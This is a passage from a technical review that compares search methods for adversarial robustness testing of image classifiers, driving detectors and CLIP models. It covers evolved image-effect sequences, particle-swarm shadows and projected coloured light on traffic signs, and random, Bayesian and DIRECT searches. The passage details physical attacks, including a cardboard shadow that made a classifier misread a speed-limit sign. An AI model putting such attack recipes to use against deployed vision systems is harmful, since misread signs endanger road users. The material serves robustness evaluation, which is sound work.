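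Sun and colleagues ran the search on one classifier, VGG19, and reused the resulting list of effects on four others. On CIFAR-10, the list was rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness. The baseline, an earlier method called composite semantic perturbations, applies each of the five effects once. Both methods can apply the effects in a fixed order or reorder them for each batch of images. The table gives success rates on 10,000 test images and the time each attack took, excluding the time spent searching for the list.

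| Classifier | Baseline, fixed order | Evolved list, fixed order | Baseline, reordered | Evolved list, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 53.4% (51 s) | 67.7% (46 s) | 77.7% (381 s) | 85.2% (315 s) |
| ResNet18 | 45.6% (61 s) | 64.6% (50 s) | 70.9% (544 s) | 83.5% (439 s) |
| GoogleNet | 44.5% (184 s) | 66.3% (143 s) | 70.9% (2,044 s) | 84.1% (1,568 s) |
| DenseNet121 | 48.0% (202 s) | 66.1% (154 s) | 73.5% (2,165 s) | 83.7% (1,664 s) |
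| MobileNetV2 | 53.0% (86 s) | 70.9% (66 s) | 79.4% (816 s) | 88.7% (634 s) |

The evolved list did better in every comparison on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with effects applied in a fixed order, it raised success rates from 71–94% to 88–97%. The time savings can be explained by the number of gradient steps rather than by evolution. The baseline took ten steps, two for each of its five effects, while the evolved CIFAR-10 list took seven, one for each effect. Reordering the baseline's effects was also more effective than evolving a longer list with a fixed order, but it took roughly 7 to 11 times as long as running the baseline in a fixed order.

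The longer lists may also slightly exceed the original limits. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the interval does not strictly bound the total change, because the second occurrence acts on an image the first has already altered. For example, if the permitted saturation factor is 0.7 to 1.3 and each of two steps may use 0.85 to 1.15, two steps at the upper limit give a combined factor of 1.32.

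The comparison with random search has a more serious problem. On a defended ImageNet classifier, the study reports success rates of 43.6% for random search over variable-length lists and 55.0% for neighbourhood search. But the list it gives for random search is identical to the one the full method found on VGG19. There are 390,625 possible lists of eight effects, so an independent random search would be very unlikely to find the same one. The 43.6% may instead be the success rate of the VGG19 list transferred to the defended classifier, in which case the gap measures the benefit of searching again on that classifier.

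For lists that use each effect once, random search reached 25.8% and neighbourhood search 32.1%. Only 120 such lists exist, so trying all of them would have been feasible and a stronger baseline. This comparison doesn't measure how much the genetic algorithm contributed, because neither method used it. The evidence that longer lists helped is stronger.

### Particle swarms and shadows

Particle swarm optimization also uses a population, but it moves settings through the parameter space instead of recombining them, and each setting, or particle, has a position $q$ and a velocity $v$. In each round, the update is

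$$v\leftarrow Wv+C_1\kappa_1(q_{\text{own}}-q)+C_2\kappa_2(q_{\text{group}}-q),\qquad q\leftarrow q+v,$$

where $q_{\text{own}}$ is the best position that particle has found, $q_{\text{group}}$ is the best that any particle has found, $W$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed weights, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used particle swarm optimization to place a triangular shadow on a traffic sign. The search adjusts six parameters, the coordinates of the triangle's corners, to lower the classifier's confidence in the true class. They first tried estimating gradients from queries, but the estimates exploded or vanished. They suspect this happened because the coordinates are whole pixels and each pixel is either inside or outside the shadow.

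The attack stops at the first misclassification and can restart up to four times. The table gives its results on test images from LISA (US signs) and GTSRB (German signs). The middle row uses the average darkness the team measured in photographs of real shadows.

| Lightness remaining in shadow | LISA: success | LISA: mean queries | GTSRB: success | GTSRB: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 27 | 97.4% | 98 |
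| 43% | 98.2% | 91 | 90.5% | 127 |
| 70% | 72.7% | 293 | 66.7% | 343 |

The query counts cover only successful attacks. Failed attacks use up all their restarts, so the average number of queries per image is higher, especially for faint shadows. For dark shadows, the swarm may have contributed little. A swarm of 50 particles, the size used in a later attack with reflected light, needs 50 queries to score its random starting positions. If Zhong and colleagues used a similar size, an average of 27 queries would mean that most successes on LISA came from the random start.

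The team also tested a real shadow, using cardboard to cast it on a US speed-limit sign and filming the sign while approaching. The classifier misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, reading 25 as 35 in 96% of them. To make the shadow reliable, the team had scored each candidate during the search on the original picture and ten randomly altered copies, which took 11 queries per candidate instead of one.

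In another test, Zhong and colleagues simulated how the shadow of a fixed piece of cardboard moves with the sun. One German sign was misread only between 8:28:07 and 8:30:52 a.m. The sun moves by at most about 0.7° in that time, so a coarse grid of sun angles could easily miss the failure.

As a defence, the team retrained the classifiers with a random shadow on each training image in every epoch, because searching for the worst shadow each time would have taken too long. The attack's success rate fell to 59% on LISA and 74% on GTSRB, and successful attacks needed about 850 and 465 queries respectively. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) later extended the shadow attack to Street View images of signs. The reflected-light attack in *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also searches over the colour and transparency of the light,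 and achieved success rates above 99% on digital images.

### Coloured light in 2026

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, used a genetic algorithm to optimise a triangle of coloured light projected into a scene. Of the nine genes, two set the triangle's position, one its size, three its colour and three the angles that fix its corners. The triangle is half transparent and covers at most about 5% of a square image. The algorithm used tournament selection, a crossover rate of 0.8 and a mutation rate of 0.1. It ran a population of 50 for up to 200 generations, or about 10,000 queries per image, and stopped at the first misclassification.

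The table gives accuracy on 300 photographs for four versions of CLIP. Its last three columns compare different scores for the same light attack.

| Model | No attack | Shadow attack | Light: probability | Light: log-probability | Light: log-probability and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 84% | 44% | 31% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 82% | 40% | 28% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 95% | 53% | 39% | 36% |
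| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 79% | 16% | 13% | 11% |

The light attack did far more damage than the shadow attack, but this does not mean that genetic algorithms are better than particle swarms, because the two attacks changed the pictures differently and may have had different budgets. In *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimized rain and light with CMA-ES. They report exactly the same shadow results, so both teams probably took them from an earlier study. The survey by Dong and colleagues describes two fairer designs, which compare either the results at an equal budget or the budget needed to reach the same target.

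Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking of the settings, so the two scores should have produced equivalent searches, yet accuracy differed by 12 to 14 points on three of the models. That difference is too large to be chance on 300 images, so the runs probably differed in some other way. Adding entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many classes, does change the ranking, and it lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 5 points.

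Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the light with a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout. This physical attack caused errors in real scenes, but the models' relative vulnerability differed from that under the digital attack. OpenAI CLIP had the lowest accuracy under the digital attack but was among the models that the physical light fooled less often.

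## Query efficiency against random search

Random search draws each setting independently from the permitted set $S$ and keeps the one with the highest loss. It needs no tuning, and all its queries can run at the same time. A guided method should find settings with a higher loss than random search does with the same number of queries, but the tests of the Adversarial Examiner and CMA-Search did not include this comparison.

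### How many random draws a failure takes

If a fraction $p$ of the settings makes the classifier fail, $n$ random draws include at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$, a 95% chance requires 299 draws, as given earlier. Worst-of-10, which some training methods use as their inner search, reaches the worst 10% of $S$ only 65% of the time.

Random search also has an advantage over guided search when it finds no failures. By the same formula, if 299 random draws produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of settings fail. A guided search that finds no failures does not support such an estimate, because its queries are not a random sample of $S$.

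Having many parameters can make $p$ very small. Suppose the classifier fails only when every parameter lies in a bad interval that covers 20% of its range, such as thick fog, a low sun and a large turn to the right. With $d$ parameters, $p=0.2^d$.

| Parameters that must be bad | Share of settings that fail | Draws for a 50% chance | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 17 | 74 |
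| 3 | 0.8% | 87 | 373 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 10,831 | 46,807 |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 1.4 million | 5.9 million |

At one second per query, the three-parameter search takes about six minutes and the nine-parameter search takes 68 days.

### When only two of nine parameters matter

The last row assumes that all nine parameters have to be bad at once. If only fog and sun elevation cause the failure and the other seven parameters have no effect, $p$ is 4% again and 74 draws are enough, even if the tester doesn't know which two parameters matter.

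A grid lacks this advantage. With five levels for each of nine parameters, it takes almost two million queries but covers only 25 different combinations of fog and sun, while the 74 random draws cover 74.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, call this property low effective dimension. When they tuned seven neural network training settings, such as the learning rate, only one to four mattered much for any one dataset, although which ones varied, and 8 to 16 random trials were usually enough. On a harder problem with up to 32 settings, 128 random trials did better than a careful manual search on one dataset, equally well on four and worse on three. The manual search used only 41 trials on average, so people who adjusted their choices to earlier results evidently got more out of each trial.

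Bergstra and Bengio also simulated a search for a hidden target that filled 1% of a cube with three or five dimensions. Latin hypercube sampling did no better than independent draws. A Sobol sequence, which places new points in the gaps between old ones, did better by a few percentage points, mostly between 100 and 300 trials. It requires no extra queries, so it is a slightly stronger baseline.

Rendering parameters may often have a low effective dimension too. Galella and colleagues found that camera distance and elevation influenced classifiers more than the lights did. So the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how badly random search will do.

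### What the theory guarantees for a Gaussian process

Srinivas and colleagues use regret, the amount by which a query's score falls short of the true maximum, to prove that the upper confidence bound (UCB) approaches the worst setting. If $R_n$ is the total regret after $n$ queries, the best query's regret is at most the average, $R_n/n$.

The proof has three steps.

1. Choose the weight $\lambda_t$ large enough that, with high probability, the true score at every setting stays within $\lambda_t$ standard deviations of the predicted mean.
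2. UCB queries the setting with the highest value of mean plus $\lambda_t$ standard deviations. That value is at least as high as the true maximum, so the query's regret is at most $2\lambda_t\sigma_{t-1}(s_t)$. A query can have a large regret only where the model was very uncertain.
3. Querying an uncertain setting also reduces the uncertainty around it, which limits how often this can happen. The limit depends on $\gamma_n$, the most information that any $n$ queries can give about the score.

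Apart from a small additive constant, the result is

$$R_n\le\sqrt{C\,n\,\lambda_n^2\,\gamma_n},$$

where $C$ depends on the noise. For a smooth function, each score says a lot about its neighbours, so new queries soon add little information and $\gamma_n$ grows slowly. With the squared-exponential kernel it grows at most like $(\log n)^{d+1}$. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\nu$, it can grow like a power of $n$, and the bound on the average regret shrinks roughly as

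$$n^{-\nu/(2\nu+d(d+1))}.$$

With the common choice $\nu=5/2$, halving this bound takes about 111 times as many queries for three parameters and 270 billion times as many for nine. Much of that increase comes from a loose proof, which later analyses have tightened, but some growth with the number of parameters is unavoidable. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) shows that, for a Matérn kernel, the number of noisy queries any method needs to reach a remaining gap $\epsilon$ on the hardest functions grows at least as fast as $(1/\epsilon)^{2+d/\nu}$. Halving the gap then multiplies this minimum by about 9 for three parameters and 49 for nine.

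The prospects are much better without noise. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, prove that a related method's regret eventually falls like

$$e^{-\tau n/(\ln n)^{d/4}},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the shape of the function near its peak. Each halving of the gap then takes a roughly constant number of extra queries. Random search has to multiply its queries instead. Near a smooth peak the score drops with the square of the distance, so the region within $\epsilon$ of the maximum has a volume proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$. Halving $\epsilon$ takes 2.8 times as many draws with three parameters and 23 times as many with nine.

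This is the clearest theoretical case for guided search, but it concerns refining a peak after finding it and provides little evidence about a budget of a few hundred queries. Leaving out constants, the bound of Srinivas and colleagues for the squared-exponential kernel allows an average regret after 500 queries of 1.7 with three parameters and 415 with nine. The score's prior standard deviation is at most 1 in these units, so neither figure rules anything out. *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021) studies budgets too small to find the maximum. Its guarantee for a finite list of settings is the same for every prior covariance, so a smoother score doesn't improve it.

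### Why a network's loss may break the assumptions

The main theorem assumes that the score is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and that steep slopes are very unlikely. The squared-exponential kernel and Matérn kernels with $\nu$ above 2 meet the slope condition, but the roughest common Matérn kernel, with $\nu=1/2$, violates it. *Adv3D* uses a Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$ because its scores are uneven, and this value is outside the range that Srinivas and colleagues list as meeting the condition.

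A second theorem does not assume that the function is drawn at random. It covers any fixed function whose norm, a measure of roughness under the kernel, is below a known limit, but its bound on total regret is weaker. With $\nu=5/2$ and three parameters, the original version of this bound grows faster than the number of queries, so it guarantees nothing.

A classifier's loss can violate these conditions. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, so the loss has kinks. The margin also has a kink wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. Jumps are a bigger problem, because no function with a jump has a finite norm under these smooth kernels. An ordinary renderer produces small jumps when an object's edge crosses a pixel, and a detector produces large ones when it drops a box. The steepness of the loss can also vary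 more than a standard kernel allows.

The proof no longer applies to an image model, so evidence for Bayesian optimization there has to come from experiments. The method may still work, because a surrogate can guide the search towards worse weather without being exactly right.

Wang and colleagues make a weaker assumption, Lipschitz continuity, which means that the score never changes faster than some rate $K$, so it can have kinks but not jumps. They prove that rotating, shifting and scaling a photograph satisfies this assumption if the software blends neighbouring pixels smoothly, and they rely on earlier work to show that the networks satisfy it too. Finding the smallest valid $K$ for a network is computationally intractable in general, so a practical method has to work without knowing that value.

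### Dividing the space into thirds

Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published DIRECT, an optimization method that uses no randomness, in their 1993 paper *Lipschitzian optimization without the Lipschitz constant*.

For the stop sign, DIRECT first queries the middle of the cube, where the fog density is 0.3, the sun is at 40° and the camera points straight ahead. It then moves one parameter at a time by a third of its range in each direction, which gives fog densities of 0.1 and 0.5, sun elevations of about 17° and 63°, and yaws of 20° to either side. After these seven queries, it cuts the cube into seven boxes, each with a queried setting at its centre. It cuts first along the parameter whose shift produced the highest loss, which puts that shifted setting in one of the two largest boxes, each a third of the cube.

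DIRECT then has to decide which boxes to cut next. Let $c$ be the centre of a box and $\delta$ half its longest side. If the score cannot change faster than $K$, no setting in the box can score above

$$L(c)+K\delta.$$

Increasing $K$ shifts the preference from boxes with high scores to large, unexplored boxes. Since $K$ is unknown, DIRECT cuts the boxes that would have the highest limit for some value of $K$, and skips those that offer only a negligible improvement. One of the largest boxes always qualifies, so the search eventually reaches every part of the cube. After $T$ rounds, the remaining gap is below $K(T+1)^{-1/d}$. Halving that bound takes 8 times as many rounds with three parameters and 512 times as many with nine.

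Wang and colleagues tested a version of DIRECT that divides more boxes per round to make use of a graphics card's ability to classify many images at once. They applied it to ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, with rotations up to 20°, shifts up to 22.4 pixels and scaling up to 10%. ResNet50 classified 74% of the unchanged photographs correctly. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each search.

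| Changes | Parameters | Random draws | Grid search | DIRECT version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Shift | 2 | 59% | 59% | 57% |
| Shift and scaling | 3 | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| All three | 4 | 49% | 46% | 46% |

Random draws matched the grid with one or two parameters and came within three points of it with three or four. The DIRECT column is slightly stricter than the others because a photograph counts as safe there only if an estimated lower bound on the margin stays above zero. The random search had a generous budget, so these figures don't show which method needs fewer queries. But a tester who has only a few parameters and can run many queries can come close to the grid's results with random draws alone.

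### Six cameras and up to 24 parameters

*A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* compares random search, DIRECT and Bayesian optimization on a larger problem. The detectors use images from six cameras around a car to mark the surrounding objects on a map seen from above. Each camera has its own parameters, so colour shift has 18 (hue, saturation and brightness for each camera), scaling and translation together have 24 (four per camera), and motion blur has 12 (two per camera).

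The usual measure of such a detector, mean average precision, makes a poor search score because it jumps. The evaluation matches a predicted box to a real object of the same class if their centres lie within a distance $\tau$ on the map. A small change in the picture can move a box across that limit and suddenly remove the match, while other changes have no effect on the count. The researchers therefore maximize

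$$L=\sum_{v=1}^{V}\min(D_v,\tau),$$

where $V$ is the number of real objects and $D_v$ is the distance from object $v$ to the nearest predicted box of its class.

Suppose $\tau$ is 2 metres and three objects have their nearest boxes at 0.5, 1.9 and 6 metres. The score is $0.5+1.9+2=4.4$, with two matches. If the second box moves to 2.1 metres, the number of matches falls to one, but the score rises only to 4.5. Because the score rises gradually as a box approaches the limit, the search can measure progress before the match is lost. The cap at $\tau$ means the search gains nothing by pushing a lost box further away. The score can still jump if the detector deletes a box or changes its class.

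The study also introduces SimpleDIRECT, which cuts fewer boxes per round because these detectors can't process several queries at once. It gives each promising box the value

$$L(c)+0.5\,\delta\,\hat K,$$

where $\hat K$ is the steepest slope observed near the box's centre. It cuts the $R-1$ boxes with the highest values plus the largest box, which preserves the guarantee that the search eventually reaches everywhere. The researchers tried $R$ from 1 to 4 and settled on 3.

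Every search had at most 2,000 queries per frame, where a frame is one set of six pictures. The comparison used five frames and two versions of the PETR detector, with different image-processing networks (ResNet50 and VoVNet). With the frames unchanged, they matched an average of 38.4 and 36.4 objects per frame, respectively. The table gives the matches left after each search, with the distance score in brackets. Fewer matches mean a stronger attack. The two fixed settings put every parameter at its upper or lower limit. Bayesian optimization used expected improvement.

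| Detector | Method | Colour | Scaling and translation | Motion blur | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Random search | 24.4 (37.1) | 19.6 (41.6) | 23.6 (39.4) | 8.2 |
| ResNet50 | Fixed, upper limit | 28.8 (40.3) | 19.2 (52.6) | 36.0 (34.3) | – |
| ResNet50 | Fixed, lower limit | 23.4 (43.4) | 21.4 (51.4) | 36.2 (34.9) | – |
| ResNet50 | DIRECT | 24.0 (45.9) | 13.8 (56.9) | 22.4 (48.3) | 9.5 |
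| ResNet50 | SimpleDIRECT | 23.2 (47.1) | 14.4 (55.3) | 21.4 (48.5) | 9.6 |
| ResNet50 | Bayesian optimization | 19.8 (48.5) | 15.6 (54.1) | 23.2 (46.4) | 55.1 |
| VoVNet | Random search | 27.6 (42.6) | 10.8 (47.5) | 9.8 (51.0) | 7.6 |
| VoVNet | Fixed, upper limit | 31.0 (38.5) | 13.4 (55.3) | 30.4 (40.6) | – |
| VoVNet | Fixed, lower limit | 27.2 (40.4) | 23.4 (49.2) | 31.0 (39.6) | – |
| VoVNet | DIRECT | 27.2 (41.5) | 9.4 (57.9) | 7.0 (58.3) | 7.8 |
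| VoVNet | SimpleDIRECT | 26.0 (43.7) | 7.2 (59.0) | 7.0 (58.3) | 7.8 |
| VoVNet | Bayesian optimization | 24.8 (44.4) | 7.6 (58.7) | 9.6 (56.6) | 29.0 |

DIRECT and Bayesian optimization both left fewer matches than random search in all six comparisons, but the advantage varied a lot. On ResNet50, Bayesian optimization removed 4.6 more matches per frame than random search under colour shift but only 0.4 more under motion blur. DIRECT and Bayesian optimization each beat the other in three comparisons, with Bayesian optimization ahead in both colour comparisons and DIRECT ahead in both motion blur comparisons.

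The smallest differences mean very little with five frames. DIRECT and random search differ by 0.4 matches on ResNet50's colour shift, which is two objects out of 192. The researchers report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much another 2,000 random draws would have changed the result. They also chose $R=3$ on the same five frames, which slightly favours SimpleDIRECT.

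The fixed settings are surprisingly competitive. Putting every colour parameter at its lower limit took one query and left 23.4 matches on ResNet50. Both DIRECT and a random search with 2,000 draws left more. DIRECT changes one parameter at a time, so it takes many rounds to reach a corner of an 18-dimensional cube. Anyone running such a search could include both fixed settings in the starting queries, which would add only two queries.

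The random-search rows also look odd. On ResNet50's colour shift, random search left fewer matches than the upper limit (24.4 against 28.8) but had a lower distance score (37.1 against 40.3). The same happens under scaling and translation, compared with the lower limit on ResNet50 and both limits on VoVNet. This could be because random search kept the draw with the fewest matches, while the guided methods kept the one with the highest score. Comparing matches would then favour random search, while comparing scores would favour the guided methods.

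### Why random search struggled with six cameras

Random search has particular difficulty when each camera has its own settings, because a draw that is damaging for one camera is usually ordinary for the others. Suppose the total damage were a sum of six independent, normally distributed contributions, one per camera and equally variable. The most damaging of 2,000 joint draws would then achieve only $1/\sqrt6$, or about 41%, of the increase over average damage available from combining each camera's most damaging setting. Most objects appear mainly in one camera, so a tester could get a much stronger random baseline by taking each camera's most damaging setting from the same 2,000 draws and trying the combination with one more query.

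Real weather also affects all six cameras together. If they shared one hue, saturation and brightness, the colour search would have three parameters instead of 18, and random search would probably do much better. Separate settings make more sense for modelling differences between individual cameras.

The 18 parameters don't matter equally. When SimpleDIRECT could change only the brightness, it left 23.6 matches on ResNet50, compared with 23.2 when it could change all three colour parameters. On VoVNet, it left 28.2 with brightness alone and 26.0 with all three. The appendix that reports this gives a limit of 2,500 queries for results identical to those the main comparison lists under a limit of 2,000, so either the extra 500 queries changed nothing or one of the limits is wrong.

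DIRECT's guarantee is too loose to be useful at this size. Even after 2,000 rounds, the bound on the remaining gap would be 53% of $K$ with 12 parameters and 73% with 24, and a budget of 2,000 queries allows far fewer rounds. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain DIRECT's good results on motion blur, which come from how these detectors behave.

The study's larger test is harder to interpret. The researchers searched for bad settings on 300 of its 6,019 frames and reused each result on the frames that followed. The random baseline got five draws on every frame, or about 30,000 queries in total, while the guided search could have used 750,000 at the 2,500 queries per frame used elsewhere in the study. For one detector, PolarFormer, mean average precision fell from 0.500 to 0.460 under random colour shifts and to 0.019 under the reused settings. But on a smaller set of frames, where the search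 ran on every frame, its mean average precision was 0.329. Reused settings should do less damage than settings found for the frame itself, so something besides the search probably differed between the two tests.

### Making the comparison fair

Comparing methods at equal queries can favour a different method than comparing them at equal time. In the 55.1 minutes that Bayesian optimization took on ResNet50, random search could have made about 13,400 draws instead of 2,000. On VoVNet it could have made about 7,600. The extra draws might not have changed the result much. If the scores were normally distributed, going from 2,000 to 13,400 draws would raise the expected maximum only from 3.4 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

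The overhead is uncertain. Fitting the surrogate should take the same time for both detectors, yet the extra time over random search was 47 minutes for one and 21 for the other, or 1.4 and 0.6 seconds per query over 2,000 queries. This overhead would hardly matter if rendering took a minute, but it is longer than the query itself when a query takes a quarter of a second. A study should therefore report the best score so far against both the number of queries and the elapsed time.

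Best-so-far scores avoid a problem with the Adversarial Examiner's results, which were hard to interpret because they used the last query in place of the worst one. All methods also need the same rule for choosing the best query and the same parameter limits. In Sun and colleagues' attack, the evolved lists of image changes could slightly exceed the baseline's limits, which gave them a small advantage unrelated to search.

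Random search can be repeated without extra queries. Bergstra and Bengio point out that one long random experiment can be treated as many short ones. A tester who has made 2,000 random draws can split them into 40 runs of 50 and see how much the best of 50 varies. Guided searches need separate runs because each query depends on the earlier ones. DIRECT gives the same result every time on a deterministic score, so repeating it is useful only on more images.

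The tester also has to decide in advance how many failures to look for. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) compared guided and random search on three models and found failure rates of 26.3% with guided search against 9.9% with random search, 23.3% against 6.4%, and 10.4% against 1.5%. The relative advantage was largest for the most robust model. But at a random failure rate of 9.9%, 29 random draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and at 1.5%, 199 draws do. Guided search would therefore improve little on random search for finding a single failure, but much more for collecting many.

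Noisy scores can bias a comparison between targeted and random search if the two are scored differently. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) searched 120 simulated models of a device that computes with waves for the worst manufacturing errors within tolerance. In every model, targeted search found a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices, though by as little as 6%. In a second test, each random device also had its own extra random errors. The study averaged the targeted result over 20 fresh sets of these errors but took the highest of 200 single random results, and targeted search lost in four models. This comparison favored random search because noise inflates the maximum of many scores but tends to cancel out in an average. It would be fairer to retest the winners of both searches on the same fresh errors.

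The best template for such a comparison comes from work on a different kind of network, the world model, which predicts the results of a robot's actions. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for starting conditions under which a world model makes large errors. They gave each method 64 queries over 12,016 valid conditions and repeated the search 64 times with matched random starts. Random search reached a fixed error threshold in 10.9% of runs, Gaussian-process UCB in 40.6%, and their own method, which adds changes to one parameter at a time, in 54.7%.

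Under the random-search formula, a 10.9% success rate with 64 draws implies that about 0.18% of conditions pass the threshold. Random search would need roughly 290 draws to succeed in 40.6% of runs, so UCB was about 4.5 times as efficient. That estimate is based on only seven successful random runs, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11. The difference between UCB and the new method is even less certain (p = 0.061). Confirming a gap of that size with unpaired runs would take about 190 runs per method.

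Shi and colleagues also retested selected conditions on random seeds that the search had not used, and the errors remained high. In another set of 3,510 conditions, they measured the neighbours of the worst ones found. The average error there was 1.252, compared with at most 0.608 around ordinary conditions, so the search had found regions of high error and not just isolated points. Their method helped most when the parameters were of different kinds and interacted. Standard search sometimes worked better when there were few parameters or all were of one kind.

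## Query efficiency against gradient methods

Each query gives a derivative-free search only the score. A gradient method also gets the slope of the score in every parameter, which shows which way to change the fog, sun and yaw to raise the loss. This advantage is decisive for attacks on pixels but much smaller when there are only a handful of parameters. In several experiments, a few random draws reduced the model's performance more than many gradient steps did.

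### What one gradient costs

Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so a common rule of thumb is that a gradient takes as long as three forward passes. An attack doesn't need gradients for the weights, so its total can be closer to two. A gradient for scene parameters also needs a backward pass through the renderer.

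If the renderer has no backward pass, finite differences can estimate the slopes from queries. The search changes one parameter at a time by a small amount $h$ and divides the change in the score by $h$. There are two common versions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{L(s+h e_i)-L(s)}{h}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{L(s+\tfrac h2 e_i)-L(s-\tfrac h2 e_i)}{h},$$

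where $e_i$ is a step of length 1 along parameter $i$. Forward differences, on the left, need $d+1$ queries for $d$ parameters. Central differences need $2d$ but are more accurate on a smooth score, because their error shrinks with $h^2$ instead of $h$. The table counts the cost in forward passes through the classifier and leaves out rendering.

| Parameters | Gradient | Forward differences | Central differences |
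|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 24 | 3 | 25 | 48 |
| 150,528 (pixels) | 3 | 150,529 | 301,056 |

A gradient takes as much computation as three queries. It provides 150,529 numbers over pixels (one score and a slope for each pixel value), but only four over fog, sun and yaw, one more than three ordinary queries would give. Finite-difference queries are also independent, so a graphics card can process them as one batch.

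A slow differentiable renderer can remove the advantage of gradient methods even at 24 parameters. Suppose an ordinary renderer takes as long as one forward pass, and a differentiable one takes 100 times as long. A query then takes as long as 2 forward passes and a gradient as long as at least 103, which is enough time for 51 queries. Central differences over 24 parameters need only 48. The speed gap between the two renderers can be even larger, as it was for Alcorn and colleagues.

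### How gradients mislead

A gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current setting, so a gradient search can get stuck at a low peak. Suppose the stop sign's loss has a low peak at a yaw of 12° and a high one at −28°. A search that starts at 5° climbs to 12° and stays there, however accurate its gradients are. Gradients also give little guidance where the classifier is almost certain of "stop" over a wide range of settings, because the slopes there are all close to zero.

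Edges produce jumps in brightness that a gradient can miss. For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 0.8 when it shows a sign and 0.2 when it shows the road behind it. A renderer that checks only the centre of the pixel returns 0.8 until the sign's edge passes the centre, and 0.2 afterwards. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the gradient leaves out the effect of the moving edge. The same thing happens at the edge of a shadow when the sun moves.

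Differentiable renderers handle edges in different ways. The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues used, replaces the abrupt change in pixel values at an edge with a gradual one. Redner samples extra points along the edges. The renderer that Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built for *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* ignores changes in visibility, on the grounds that they don't matter for infinitesimal steps. This makes it fast, but a search takes finite steps, over which changes in visibility can matter.

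Finite differences can register a jump if $h$ is large enough, but Alcorn and colleagues used $h=0.001$. Turning an object by 0.001 radians moves a point 100 pixels from its centre by only 0.1 pixels, so few edge pixels change, and the estimated slope depends heavily on which ones do. A small $h$ also magnifies noise. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, a central difference with this $h$ has an error of about $1{,}400\sigma$.

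### Rotations and shifts of photographs

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested gradient methods under favourable conditions. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of their size. The software blended neighbouring pixels smoothly, so exact gradients were available for the rotation angle and both shifts.

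Their first-order attack took 200 gradient steps from a random start. They compared it with worst-of-10, which keeps the most damaging of ten random settings, and with a grid of 775 settings (five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles). The table gives the accuracy after each attack. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The "augmented" classifiers were trained on randomly rotated and shifted images.

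| Classifier | Unchanged images | One random change | First-order | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0% | 90.9% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
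| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0% | 68.6% | 66.1% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

At three forward passes per step, the first-order attack takes 600 passes, 60 times as many as worst-of-10, yet it reduced every classifier's accuracy by less. The grid search takes only slightly more passes than the first-order attack and reduced accuracy far more. A later study, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), also found grid search the strongest attack. It tried a finer grid of 7,500 settings on some of its classifiers, and their accuracy fell only a little further, so a coarse grid probably comes close to the true worst case for these changes.

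Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images and found many low peaks, along with large flat regions on MNIST. The angles that fooled a classifier often formed several separate intervals. With three parameters, it matters a lot which peak a search reaches, whereas earlier work on pixel noise had found that different gradient searches end at peaks of similar height.

Low peaks can't fully explain why the gradient attack did so poorly. On the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random change. Even a search that climbs from a random start to a low peak should end with a higher loss than it started with. The poor result may therefore be partly due to the particular attack used. A version that kept the most damaging setting it visited would have done at least as well as its starting point.

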